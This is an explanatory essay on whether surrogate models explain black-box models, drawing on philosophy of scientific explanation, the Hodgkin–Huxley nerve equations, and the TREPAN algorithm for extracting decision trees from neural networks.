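# Surrogate models as explanations of black-box models: when an approximation explains and when it only describes

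## What a surrogate model is, and what counts as an explanation

A surrogate model is a simple model that imitates a complicated one. The complicated model is called a black box, either because its workings are too complex for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps them secret. To learn how a black box behaves, researchers can feed it many inputs, record the outputs, and fit a readable surrogate to these input-output pairs. The surrogate might be a short list of rules, a weighted sum of a few variables, or a decision tree, which uses a series of yes-or-no questions to reach a result.

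Engineers have long used surrogates as fast stand-ins for slow simulations, and for that purpose a close imitation is enough. In explainable AI (XAI), researchers also use surrogates to explain black-box models. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, describe explaining a black box as "finding a more interpretable surrogate model approximating the original one". Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, observe that most research in the field produces approximations of this sort. They add that the field has in effect given a new meaning to "explanation", a word that philosophy, law and the social sciences already used in a fairly well-defined way.

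The older usage separates explaining from describing. Mattioli and colleagues trace the distinction to Aristotle's contrast between "knowledge why" and "knowledge that". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates it with a field guide to birds, which may describe a species' appearance accurately without explaining why the species looks that way. A surrogate's accuracy likewise does not establish that it explains anything.

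### How to build a surrogate

Write *f* for the black box and *g* for the surrogate. The recipe is much the same whatever the two models are:

1. Choose some inputs, x₁ to xₙ. They can be real cases, such as last year's loan applications, or cases that the builder makes up.
2. Run *f* on every input and record the outputs, f(x₁) to f(xₙ). These outputs serve as labels.
3. Settle on a class of models simple enough to read, and within that class find the *g* that makes this sum as small as possible:

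average of L(f(xᵢ), g(xᵢ)) over the n inputs + λ × Ω(g)

The term L measures disagreement on a single input. For yes-or-no outputs it is usually 0 when *f* and *g* match and 1 when they differ; for numerical outputs it is often the squared difference. Ω(g) measures how complex the surrogate is, for instance by counting the questions in a decision tree. The builder picks the number λ, which sets how much weight complexity gets relative to disagreement. With λ at 0.01, adding a question to a tree is worthwhile only if it reduces disagreement by more than one percentage point. Many builders drop the penalty and cap the size of the surrogate instead, which has roughly the same effect.

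This formula includes neither real-world outcomes nor the inner workings of *f*. The surrogate of a lender's model depends on whom the model approved, not on who repaid. If two black boxes give the same outputs on the chosen inputs, they get the same surrogate, however differently they work inside.

Surrogates also differ in how much of the black box they cover. A global surrogate, as Mittelstadt and colleagues define it, approximates the decisions of *f* for all possible inputs. A local surrogate approximates them for only a few inputs, typically one case and its near neighbours. To build a local surrogate, one samples inputs around the chosen case, or gives nearby inputs more weight in the average. Suppose *f* squares its input, and the case of interest is x = 1. The straight line that best fits *f* near that point is g(x) = 2x − 1. At x = 1.1 the line gives 1.20 where *f* gives 1.21, but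 at x = 3 it gives 5 where *f* gives 9.

A linear surrogate cannot match a nonlinear model everywhere, so its builder has to accept a small domain or large errors. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a trade-off between the surrogate's simplicity, the size of the domain it describes, and its accuracy there. They compare surrogates to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works for most everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Engineers know roughly where those limits are, but a person who receives a local surrogate as the explanation of a decision usually doesn't know where it stops being accurate. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that without this knowledge, the surrogate is likely to mislead.

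### Fidelity, accuracy and mechanistic faithfulness

A surrogate can be "right" in three different senses, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

Fidelity is agreement between the surrogate's outputs and the black box's outputs over a stated set of inputs. For yes-or-no decisions, it is the share of inputs on which the two agree. Fidelity depends heavily on that set. If a black box refuses 990 of 1,000 applicants, a surrogate that refuses everybody has 99% fidelity on that set but gives no information about the ten approvals.

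Accuracy is agreement between a model's outputs and what happened in the world. Developers normally estimate it by holding back part of their data during training and testing the finished model on that part. Räz (2024) describes this procedure in general form in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. Accuracy applies to both *f* and *g*, but fidelity applies only to *g*.

A surrogate is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its outputs by the same steps as the black box. For example, a program that multiplies by repeated addition and one that looks up the answer in a stored table have perfect fidelity to each other on every entry in the table, but they work differently. Writers on machine learning often call a surrogate "faithful" when they have measured only its fidelity.

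An invented lender makes the differences concrete. The lender's model looks at income alone and approves everyone above a certain line. Of 1,000 applicants it approves 500. Each application also carries a postcode flag, which is on if the applicant lives in a prosperous district, and for 950 of the applicants the flag matches the income band. Say that the 50 exceptions fall evenly on both sides:

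| | Flag on | Flag off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above the line (approved) | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Income below the line (refused) | 25 | 475 | 500 |

An outsider who can see the flags and the decisions, but not the incomes, follows the recipe and gets a one-line surrogate that approves an applicant if the flag is on. It agrees with the lender's model on 950 of 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 95%. A builder who can see incomes will get the same surrogate if they count an income threshold as more complex than a yes-or-no flag and λ is large enough that the flag's lower complexity penalty outweighs the 5% of extra disagreement.

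Fidelity constrains a surrogate's accuracy but doesn't determine it. Suppose we know that the lender's model is right about 800 of the 1,000 applicants, though in practice a lender rarely finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The surrogate disagrees with the model on 50 applicants, and exactly one of the two is right about each of them. The surrogate is therefore right about between 750 and 850 applicants. For any yes-or-no output, the two accuracies can differ by no more than the share of cases on which the models disagree. So a surrogate can be more accurate than the black box it imitates, but one that closely imitates an inaccurate model will also be inaccurate.

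The flag rule has no mechanistic faithfulness, because the lender's model compares an income with a threshold and the surrogate never receives an income. A 95% score does not reveal this difference. I think most philosophers would agree that the flag rule cannot explain the lender's decisions because of this difference, but saying why takes some work, and the best-known theory of explanation of the last century does not supply the reason.

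### Explanation as derivation from laws

Modern discussion of what counts as an explanation starts with Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), which divides an explanation into two parts. The explanandum is the sentence that describes the thing to be explained, and the explanans is the set of sentences that account for it. One of the paper's examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly because the heat reaches the glass tube first, and the tube expands, which gives the mercury more room. The mercury then rises because the heat reaches it too, and it expands much more than glass does. The explanans here contains particular facts (the tube is glass, it holds mercury, the water is hot) and general laws (how glass and mercury expand, how poorly glass conducts heat). Together they entail that the mercury will fall and then rise.

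Hempel and Oppenheim turn the pattern into four conditions. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain at least one general law that the derivation needs. It must be open to test by experiment or observation. Its sentences must be true, not just strongly supported by the evidence. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model; "nomological" comes from the Greek word for law.

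On this view, a prediction has the same form as an explanation. The same argument explains the mercury's movement if it is given afterward and predicts it if given beforehand. Hempel and Oppenheim hold that an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction. Hempel later added a version for statistical laws, in which the explanans only has to make the explanandum highly probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher Wesley Salmon, says both versions share the idea that to explain an event is to show that it was to be expected given the laws.

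Someone who accepts this has trouble denying that the flag rule is an explanation. Suppose the lender refused an applicant whose flag is off. The lender's model refuses 95% of applicants with the flag off, so the refusal was to be expected, with a probability of 0.95. That has the form of Hempel's statistical explanation. Hempel could reply that a pattern among 1,000 applicants is not a law. He made the same distinction with an invented school board whose members all happen to be bald. Being on the board does not explain why any of them is bald. But the reply weakens if income and postcode are correlated across the whole country, year after year. In any case, the standard counterexamples to Hempel use laws that nobody disputes.

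The most famous counterexample is a flagpole, which Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, credits to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. A pole 10 metres high stands on level ground with the sun 45 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the shadow must be 10 metres long, and this derivation explains the shadow's length. We can also derive the pole's height from the length of the shadow, using the same angle and the same law. This second argument meets all of Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions, as Valentino and Freitas (2022) show in *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* by writing out both directions side by side. Yet hardly anyone would accept that the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow, since somebody chose a pole of that height and the shadow had no part in the choice.

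The barometer is closer to the lender's case. When the reading on a working barometer drops sharply, a storm follows. Even if this were a strict law, so that anyone could derive and predict the storm from the reading, the reading would not explain the storm, because the same atmospheric conditions produce both. A rule that the explaining facts must come before the event would exclude a different case that Salmon lists, in which someone deduces an eclipse from the positions of the sun, moon and earth after it happened. It would not exclude the barometer, which falls before the storm arrives. If people's incomes largely determine where they can afford to live, the postcode flag is like the barometer reading, because income influences both the flag and the lender's decision.

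Salmon gave another example, in which the problem is irrelevance. No man who takes birth control pills becomes pregnant. John Jones is a man who takes them, so he does not become pregnant. The argument is valid and its premises are true, but the pills have nothing to do with the conclusion.

Salmon's diagnosis of the flagpole case is that the pole causes the shadow, not the other way round. Defenders of Hempel's approach found this of little help, because they wanted to analyse causation in terms of laws and so could not take the notion for granted. Some philosophers kept the idea of derivation and added a condition. Philip Kitcher, for instance, held that the derivations that explain are those that fit a pattern covering many phenomena, and that backward derivations like the one from the shadow cover fewer. Salmon at first proposed a statistical-relevance model, on which a factor helps to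 explain an outcome only if it changes the outcome's probability within a properly divided population.

This does better with the lender. The chance of approval is 0.5 across all applicants and 0.95 for those with the flag on, so the flag looks relevant. That relevance disappears once the applicants are divided by income, because everyone above the line is approved and everyone below it is rejected, whether the flag is on or off. But an outsider who doesn't have the incomes cannot make this division. Even complete statistics do not show what causes what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a common cause with two effects can leave the same statistical pattern as a chain in which one thing causes a second, which causes a third. The table of 1,000 applicants would look the same whether income determines address or a good address helps people get better-paid jobs.

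### Causal history and intervention

In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis argues that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history." In his example of a car crash, the icy road, the bald tyre, the drunk driver and the blind corner all contributed, each had causes of its own, and the whole history is far too large for anyone to tell. People who argue over "the" cause of the crash are mostly arguing over which part of that history matters for their purposes.

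Lewis can say what is wrong with the barometer example. On his account, a derivation from laws counts as an explanation when it gives information about causes, and a valid derivation may not do so. Suppose a beer advertisement appears on one television set. Given how broadcasting works, it follows that the same advertisement appears on the set next door. The derivation may be valid, but neither appearance caused the other, and the broadcast explains both.

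Lewis also allows explanatory information to be partial, abstract or even negative. He thinks a doctor gives some information by saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a remark often mocked as empty. It at least rules out the hypothesis that opium is inert and that somebody secretly gives each patient a real sedative. False information is a defect, but a less serious one the closer it is to the truth. This matters for surrogates because they are almost always false somewhere.

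In the lender's case, the result depends on what someone claims for the surrogate, because the same surrogate can be used to support a false claim or a true one. "The model refused you because of your postcode" gives false information about the causal history of the refusal. "The model refused you because of something that tends to go with your postcode" is true and rules out a few possibilities, such as a model that decides by lottery, but it is about as informative as saying that opium causes sleep because it has a dormitive virtue.

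Lewis says what explanatory information is about, but he doesn't offer a procedure for finding out whether a given factor belongs in the history. James Woodward's work is more useful for examining a black box. In *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, Woodward (1997) defends the view that explanations trace how one thing would change if another did. The test is to intervene on one variable, hold the others fixed, and see whether the outcome changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) states the condition more carefully. The intervention must be unconfounded, so that any effect it has on the outcome comes only through the variable in question. A randomised experiment is the standard example.

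An explanation in Woodward's sense has to answer what he calls what-if-things-had-been-different questions. The encyclopedia's example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. The strength of the field follows from Coulomb's law, the shape of the wire and the distribution of charge on it. The same law also gives the field if the wire carried more charge or were bent into a loop. The colour of the wire is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field. Likewise, the birth control pills do not explain why John Jones did not become pregnant, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

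We can apply the test to the lender by flipping every postcode flag in the same 1,000 applications and leaving the incomes alone. The lender's model changes no decisions, because it doesn't use the flag, but the surrogate predicts that all 1,000 will change. The two models agreed on 950 applicants before the flip and agree on only 50 after it, so fidelity falls from 95% to 5%. If we instead move every income to the other side of the line and leave the flags alone, the lender's model reverses all 1,000 decisions, while the surrogate predicts no change.

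Holding incomes fixed makes this a test of the lender's model. If a good address helps people get better jobs, moving house might eventually get an applicant approved by raising their income. That effect would come from the labour market, and the lender's model would still use only income.

The difference matters in practice to a refused applicant. In machine learning, a counterfactual explanation states how the input would have had to differ to change the output. According to the surrogate's counterfactual explanation, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's postcode had been in a prosperous district. But an applicant who moved to one on the same income would be refused again.

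All of this can be done without opening the black box, as long as one is allowed to run it on chosen inputs. The test could have been part of step 1 of the recipe. If the builder had generated artificial applicants with flags assigned at random, regardless of income, the flag rule would have matched the lender's model on only about half of them, and no one would have taken it for a good surrogate. The 95% reflected both the lender's model and where people with different incomes live. High fidelity on inputs that vary independently is much better evidence about causes than high fidelity on a historical file. It is still not evidence of full mechanistic faithfulness, because two programs can respond identically to every change of input but compute the response by different steps. Checking the steps also requires intervening on the intermediate quantities inside the black box.

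Woodward allows an explanation to hold over a limited range. Hooke's law, by which a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, is right for moderate extensions and fails when the spring is stretched too far. Within its range, it correctly predicts what a change in length would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a causal generalisation with a rather narrow range of invariance, meaning the set of interventions under which a generalisation continues to hold. A local surrogate might qualify as an explanation in the same way, if it gives correct answers within a small range. The flag rule has no such range, because it implies for every applicant that changing the flag alone would reverse the decision, and in the lender's model that never happens.

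Some explanations are not causal, and mathematical explanations are the usual example. Woodward (2000) presents his account as one of causal explanation only.

### The model's output and the world's behaviour

Someone asking about a lender's model may want to explain either the model or the part of the world it makes predictions about, and the two explanations need different evidence. If they ask why the model refused an applicant, the thing to explain is the model itself, either its input-output behaviour or the procedure that trained it. They might instead ask why people like this applicant fail to repay, as the model predicts. That question is about the data or the part of the world the data came from, and the model is supposed to help answer it. Räz calls the first understanding *of* a model and the second understanding *with* a model.

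The lender example shows how much an explanation of the model can differ from an explanation of repayment. "Her income was below the line" fully explains, in terms of the model's inputs, why the model refused her. It doesn't explain why people below the line default, or show whether they do. Conversely, suppose that the largest employer in one district has just closed. Living there may now be a real cause of missed payments, although the flag plays no part in any of the lender's decisions. The flag rule would then identify something that matters for repayment but would be wrong about the lender's model.

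Flipping flags in a computer file shows only what the lender's model would output for a hypothetical applicant, who will never repay or default. To learn what causes default, someone has to change people's actual circumstances or find a situation in which something else has changed them. That is slow and expensive, while flipping flags takes seconds. A surrogate is even less directly connected to real outcomes than the black box is, because it is an approximation of *f*. Its fidelity measures only how well it predicts the outputs of *f*, and the accuracy of *f* measures only how well *f* predicts what happens in the world.

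Even perfect links would not be enough to explain an outcome. Salmon recounts that sailors knew long before Newton how the tides varied with the position and phase of the moon. They could predict high water but couldn't explain it until Newton supplied the causal connection. Similarly, a black box that forecast every default correctly would let a lender predict defaults without explaining them, and a surrogate of that black box would only be a shorter way to make such predictions.

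Even if we keep the two explananda apart, people affected by a decision can have reason to care about more than a model's outputs. Räz thinks that people who say applicants only want to know why they were refused, and not how the model works, confuse what someone wants explained with what explains it. The best explanation of a refusal may depend on the parts of the model that produced it or on how developers trained the model, and a surrogate built from outputs alone leaves both out.

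## The Hodgkin–Huxley equations: accurate prediction before the mechanism was known

A nerve cell sends signals along its axon, a long thin fibre, as action potentials, which are brief spikes in the voltage across the fibre's membrane. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that predict the spike's shape, size and speed. Nobody yet knew what in the membrane let the current through, so in that respect the membrane was a black box, and Hodgkin and Huxley had fitted a fairly simple model to its inputs and outputs. Philosophers still disagree about whether the model explained the spike or only described it.

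### What Hodgkin and Huxley measured

Hodgkin and Huxley studied the axon of the squid *Loligo*, which is thick enough to hold an electrode inserted along its length. They used a voltage clamp, a circuit that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and records the current needed to keep it there. In an unclamped axon, the voltage changes the membrane's conductance (how easily ions cross it), the conductance changes the current, and the current changes the voltage. The clamp breaks this loop, so the experimenter can measure how the conductance responds to a given voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley distinguished the sodium current from the potassium current by comparing recordings in ordinary sea water with recordings in sea water that had choline in place of sodium.

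When the clamp depolarises the membrane (reduces the voltage across it), the sodium conductance rises quickly and then falls back by itself. The potassium conductance rises more slowly and stays high. In an unclamped axon, sodium ions therefore flow in and produce the spike, and potassium ions flow out and end it.

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, put this into one equation for the current through a square centimetre of membrane:

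I = C dV/dt + gₖn⁴(V − Vₖ) + gₙₐm³h(V − Vₙₐ) + gₗ(V − Vₗ)

- I is the total current, and V is how far the voltage has moved from its resting value.
- C dV/dt is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor with capacitance C.
- gₖn⁴(V − Vₖ) is the potassium current. The constant gₖ is the largest conductance the membrane can have for potassium, and Vₖ is the voltage at which potassium has no net tendency to cross.
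- gₙₐm³h(V − Vₙₐ) is the sodium current, with constants of the same kind.
- gₗ(V − Vₗ) is a small leakage current of chloride and other ions.

The gating variables n, m and h range from 0 to 1 and determine what fraction of the maximum conductance is available at a given moment. The rest of the equation is mostly Ohm's law and conservation of charge.

### Fitting the gating variables

The variable n follows the equation dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn, where α and β depend only on the voltage. If the voltage jumps, n approaches its new level exponentially. The measured potassium conductance instead rises after a delay, although it falls without one when the voltage returns to rest.

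Raising n to the fourth power reproduces both features. When n rises from 0 towards 1, it reaches 0.18 after a fifth of its time constant, but n⁴ is still only 0.001. When n falls from 1 towards 0, n⁴ loses more than half its value in the same time.

Hodgkin and Huxley recorded the potassium conductance of one axon at twelve depolarisations, from 6 to 109 millivolts, and picked the time constant that gave the best fit to each curve. They converted the results into values of α and β, pooled them with values from other axons, and drew smooth functions of voltage through the points:

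α = 0.01(V + 10) / (exp((V + 10)/10) − 1)

β = 0.125 exp(V/80)

In these formulas, V is in millivolts, with depolarisation counted as negative, and the rates are per millisecond. At rest, n is about 0.32 and n⁴ is about 0.01, so about 1% of the potassium conductance is available. At a depolarisation of 100 millivolts, n settles at 0.96 and about 86% of the conductance is available.

Hodgkin and Huxley made many of these choices for convenience. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the delay better, but they thought it was not worth the extra complication. For sodium, whose conductance rises and then falls while the voltage is constant, they could have used a single variable with a more complicated equation. They instead used two variables, m (which they cubed) for the rise and h for the fall, because that was simpler to apply.

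Hodgkin and Huxley offered a physical picture for illustration, but warned that it was unlikely to be correct. In this picture, potassium can cross the membrane only where four similar particles all occupy a certain region of it. If n is the proportion of particles in that position, n⁴ is the chance that all four are there. Sodium can cross only where there are three activating particles in place and no blocking particle.

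### What the equations predicted

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations only to data from clamped axons, whose voltage was held fixed, then tested them by calculating what an axon does when its voltage is free to change. The equations gave a spike of about the right form and duration, and a threshold of about 6 millivolts, compared with a measured 8. They also reproduced the refractory period, the short time after a spike when the axon will not fire again.

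To predict the speed of a travelling spike, Hodgkin and Huxley assumed that the speed was constant and tried different values until they found the one at which the calculated voltage returned to rest after the spike. At any other value, the voltage went towards plus or minus infinity. For a fibre whose radius, capacitance and internal resistance they had measured, they predicted a speed of 18.8 metres per second, without adjusting anything to fit the measured speed. The measured speed in the same fibre was 21.2 metres per second, so the prediction was about 11% too low.

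This is a much harder test than agreement with the records used for fitting. The postcode rule for the invented lender failed as soon as the inputs stopped following their usual pattern, whereas these equations remained accurate in conditions quite unlike those of the clamp. The clamp records were also results of intervention in Woodward's sense, since the experimenter set the voltage.

Some predictions were inaccurate. The calculated spikes were slightly too pointed because the potassium conductance rose too early even with the fourth power. The calculated exchange of potassium during each spike was also too large, and Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for that.

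### The warning in the 1952 paper

Hodgkin and Huxley cautioned that this agreement was not evidence that their equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of how the two permeabilities change over time. They wrote that equations of a very different form could no doubt have fitted the clamp records just as well, and would probably have been as good at predicting the axon's behaviour. The equations' success was therefore not evidence that the particles they had imagined existed.

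Hodgkin and Huxley had already seen one plausible mechanism fail, in which a negatively charged carrier molecule moved sodium across the membrane. Its predictions agreed reasonably well with the sodium current 0.2 milliseconds after a depolarisation. But once they knew how slowly the sodium current reached its peak, the hypothesis also required a large outward current before the inward one, which their records did not show.

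In the paragraph after this warning, Hodgkin and Huxley call voltage-driven permeability changes "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena that the equations fit. This is compatible with the warning because they claimed to explain the spike by changes in permeability, while disclaiming any explanation of why the permeability changes.

### What later work on ion channels added

The missing parts were ion channels, proteins that span the membrane and open or close in response to voltage. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that Hodgkin and Huxley's papers never refer to them. The idea of channels met resistance for years. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver (2006) quotes the physiologist Bertil Hille, who recalled that at meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare first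 that it had no mechanistic implications.

Physiologists later recorded from single channels, sequenced the proteins and examined them with X-rays. Some of the 1952 speculation now looks good. Levy (2014) notes in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* that the potassium channel has four subunits that change shape as it opens. A ball-shaped piece of protein on a chain can also block an open channel, much like the imagined blocking particle. But the subunits do not move from one side of the membrane to the other, as Hodgkin and Huxley had imagined their particles doing.

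The match between four subunits and the fourth power is weaker evidence for the equations than it looks. Hodgkin and Huxley stopped at four to keep the calculation simple. If they had sought the closest fit, they might have chosen five or six, and anyone who inferred the number of particles from the exponent would have been wrong. Craver calls such correspondences fortuitous.

Hodgkin and Huxley reasoned that if charged particles move within the membrane, the movement should produce a small current. They looked for this current but did not find it, and estimated that it could hardly exceed a few per cent of the maximum sodium current. Later researchers detected a very slight movement of charge as sodium channels activate. Craver notes that this gating charge seems to play no part in the nerve's signalling, but that any correct account of the channel has to include it. A model fitted only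 to the signalling could leave it out without losing fidelity.

### Craver's case that the equations only describe

Craver distinguishes phenomenal models, which reproduce what a system does, from mechanistic models, which show how its parts and their organisation produce that behaviour. Ptolemy's astronomy, his example of a phenomenal model, uses circles upon circles to predict where the planets will appear, but does not explain why they move. How-possibly models fall between the two. They describe parts that could produce the behaviour, without good evidence that the parts exist. For example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. Craver puts Hodgkin and Huxley's particles in this group and treats the equations for n, m and h as phenomenal. He cites the neuroscientist Michael Mauk's remark that lookup tables could have replaced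 the equations.

The equations would explain the spike by Hempel's standard, because physical laws and particular facts together entail it. In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* (2008), Craver calls the model an apparent "dream case" of explanation by laws. But he reads Hodgkin and Huxley as denying that it was an explanation. If they were right, as he thinks, derivation from laws is not enough to explain the spike. Craver bases his reading on their warning, but their claim to a "sufficient explanation" counts against that reading.

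Craver also argues that one cannot tell from equations alone what causes what, since the formula linking a pendulum's length and period, like the flagpole derivation, can be used to calculate either quantity from the other. He is right about this, but it is a weaker objection to the 1952 paper, because the experimenters set the voltage and measured how the conductance changed in response. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, argues that the model is causal and that Craver misreads the original work.

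Craver's best argument is about control. Someone who knows about the ball and chain can predict that cutting the chain will stop a sodium channel from inactivating. One can reproduce this result in the equations by keeping h from falling, but one can't learn from them that such an operation is possible. Someone who knows the mechanism can therefore answer more questions about what would happen if things were different. Craver accepts that the equations, combined with what Hodgkin and Huxley knew about ions and membranes, were a partial explanation. He calls it a mechanism sketch, meaning an incomplete description of a mechanism. It leaves out the process that changes the conductance.

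Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this into a general requirement. A mathematical model in systems or cognitive neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if there is a plausible mapping between elements of the model and elements of the mechanism; otherwise it redescribes the phenomenon. The 1952 equation met this requirement only in part. Its capacitance and ionic currents corresponded to things physiologists could already measure, but the separate variables n, m and h had no established counterparts.

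### Replies from those who think the equations explain

Weber (2008), in *Causes without Mechanisms*, argues that the curve fitting and the false assumptions about mechanism didn't affect the model's explanatory status, and emphasises that the model contains invariant generalisations. Schaffner (2006), in *Theories, Models, and Equations in Biology*, accepts that Hodgkin and Huxley relied on heuristic approximations, but he doesn't think biology needs general theories like those of physics. In his view, biological theories are collections of prototype models that researchers extend by analogy from one organism to another. He regards their approximations as a route to an explanation, though not a reductive one.

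In the most detailed reply, Levy agrees that the model does not explain how a channel opens, but he thinks it answers a different question, which is how large numbers of small molecular events add up to the smooth electrical behaviour of a whole axon. Answering that question only requires supposing that the membrane contains many gates, each either open or shut, and that each responds to voltage independently of the others. n⁴ then represents the fraction of potassium gates that are open, even if n alone represents nothing. Levy calls the omission of molecular structure a deliberate abstraction, unlike the gaps in a sketch, which still need to be filled.

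Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for independent gates. Temperature strongly affected how fast the sodium conductance rose but had little effect on its maximum, as expected if warmth makes gates open faster without adding more of them. Stronger evidence came in 1980, when Sigworth and Neher published recordings from single sodium channels, which they could make without knowing the channel's structure. Each channel switched on and off at random, in steps, and the sum of several hundred such recordings resembled the current through a whole cell.

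If single channels had instead changed their conductance gradually, or had strongly influenced one another, Levy's interpretation would have been hard to defend. Craver asks for evidence that the parts are real, which means that several independent techniques should detect them and that changing them should change the spike. Channels now meet that standard. Weber asks whether the generalisations hold under interventions, and much of the relevant evidence was available in 1952. Craver does not dispute that evidence. He grants that the equations show how some variables depend on others, just as Snell's law shows how the angle of a bent light ray depends on the materials it crosses, but he says neither explains why the dependence holds. Another experiment on the squid axon is therefore unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

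Levy doubts that redefining what the model was supposed to explain helps much, since one can always ask a further "why". He asks instead whether leaving out molecular detail brings a distinctive explanatory benefit, and points to the models that followed. In 1971 Connor and Stevens added a second potassium current to the same framework to model neurons in gastropods, the group that includes snails and slugs. The extra current accounts for these neurons' shorter spikes and for a firing rate that rises from threshold without a sudden jump.

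## TREPAN: decision trees drawn from neural networks

Hodgkin and Huxley could not look inside the nerve membrane. The owner of a neural network can read every number in it and still not know how it reaches its outputs. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are mostly right. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gives several reasons why reading the weights rarely helps. Typical networks had hundreds or thousands of them, and the effect of one input could depend on the values of others. A feature that a person would recognise often corresponded to a pattern across many hidden units, the units between input and output. (Craven is a computer scientist, not the philosopher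 Craver who criticised the Hodgkin–Huxley equations.)

In the mid-1990s, Craven and his thesis adviser, Jude Shavlik, developed TREPAN, an algorithm that fits a decision tree to a network's outputs. The tree is a global surrogate for the network.

### Rule extraction before TREPAN

Researchers had been translating networks into if-then rules since the late 1980s. Craven illustrates the task with a network that has five yes-or-no inputs and a single output unit. The inputs have weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the output is "yes" when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than 9. Three rules describe it completely. The output is "yes" if:

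- inputs 1, 2 and 3 are on;
- inputs 1 and 2 are on and input 5 is off; or
- inputs 1 and 3 are on and input 5 is off.

Such rules exist for every network with yes-or-no inputs and a fixed set of output classes, because there are finitely many combinations of input values. Finding them is hard because there are so many candidates. A rule can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out, so *n* inputs allow 3ⁿ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion for 20 inputs.

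Saito and Nakano (1988) shortened the search by limiting the number of conditions in a rule and considering only combinations that occurred in the training data, but their test could accept rules that the network did not obey. Gallant's method accepted only correct rules, though it could miss the most general ones. Other researchers wrote rules for each hidden unit and then chained them together. This came closer to describing the network's own steps, but it relied on every unit being almost fully on or off, which was often untrue. Many of these methods also required a special kind of network or training.

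### How TREPAN builds a tree

TREPAN does not use the weights at all. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, treat the network as an oracle, meaning something that will classify any input they choose to submit. The same procedure would therefore work on other black boxes. It goes as follows:

1. Run the network on all the training examples and use its outputs as the labels, whether or not they are correct.
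2. Start with a tree that has a single leaf.
3. Choose the leaf where a new question could most improve the tree's fidelity.
4. If fewer than 1,000 examples reach that leaf, make up more and have the network label them.
5. Find the question that best separates the network's classes, and split the leaf in two.
6. Repeat from step 3 until no leaf needs splitting or the tree has 15 questions.

TREPAN makes up an input by drawing each feature's value separately from that feature's marginal distribution, which is how often each value occurs in the training data regardless of the other features. The input must also satisfy the conditions on the path to the leaf. On a branch for patients over 60, for example, every made-up patient is over 60, but TREPAN draws their blood pressure and cholesterol independently of each other. Ordinary tree-learning programs run short of examples towards the bottom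 of a tree, and TREPAN avoids this because it can always make more.

The score in step 3 is reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is measured on those inputs only. The score is therefore the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at that leaf and on which the tree disagrees with the network. Suppose 40% of inputs reach one leaf, with 90% agreement, and 10% reach another, with 70% agreement. The scores are 0.04 and 0.03, so TREPAN expands the first leaf, even though the tree is less reliable at the second.

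The questions can be m-of-n tests, which an input passes if it meets at least m of n listed conditions. With such a test, the three rules of the five-input network above reduce to two questions: is input 1 on, and are at least two of the conditions "input 2 is on", "input 3 is on" and "input 5 is off" true? To build a test, TREPAN starts from the best single condition and tries adding others, either keeping m the same or raising it by one.

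TREPAN stops splitting a leaf once there is about 95% confidence that the network gives the same class to at least 95% of the inputs that reach it. Craven and Shavlik also limited trees to 15 questions, or internal nodes, to keep them readable, since an accurate description of some networks might need a very large tree. A full tree with four levels of questions has 15 internal nodes.

### Accuracy and fidelity on four datasets

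Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on 303 heart-disease cases, 468 DNA sequences that might be promoters (sites where the copying of a gene begins), 20,000 DNA sequences that might code for protein, and the voting records of 435 members of Congress. They compared it with C4.5 and ID2-of-3, two programs that learn trees directly from the data. C4.5 was a standard choice, and ID2-of-3, like TREPAN, uses m-of-n questions. All figures are for test cases not used in training.

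| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network accuracy | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| TREPAN accuracy | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| ID2-of-3 accuracy | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| C4.5 accuracy | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| TREPAN fidelity | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |

The networks were the most accurate on every dataset, and TREPAN's trees came second. TREPAN's advantage over the other trees was statistically significant on all the datasets except promoters. Its trees were also small. For protein coding they averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5's trees, although TREPAN's questions were more complicated.

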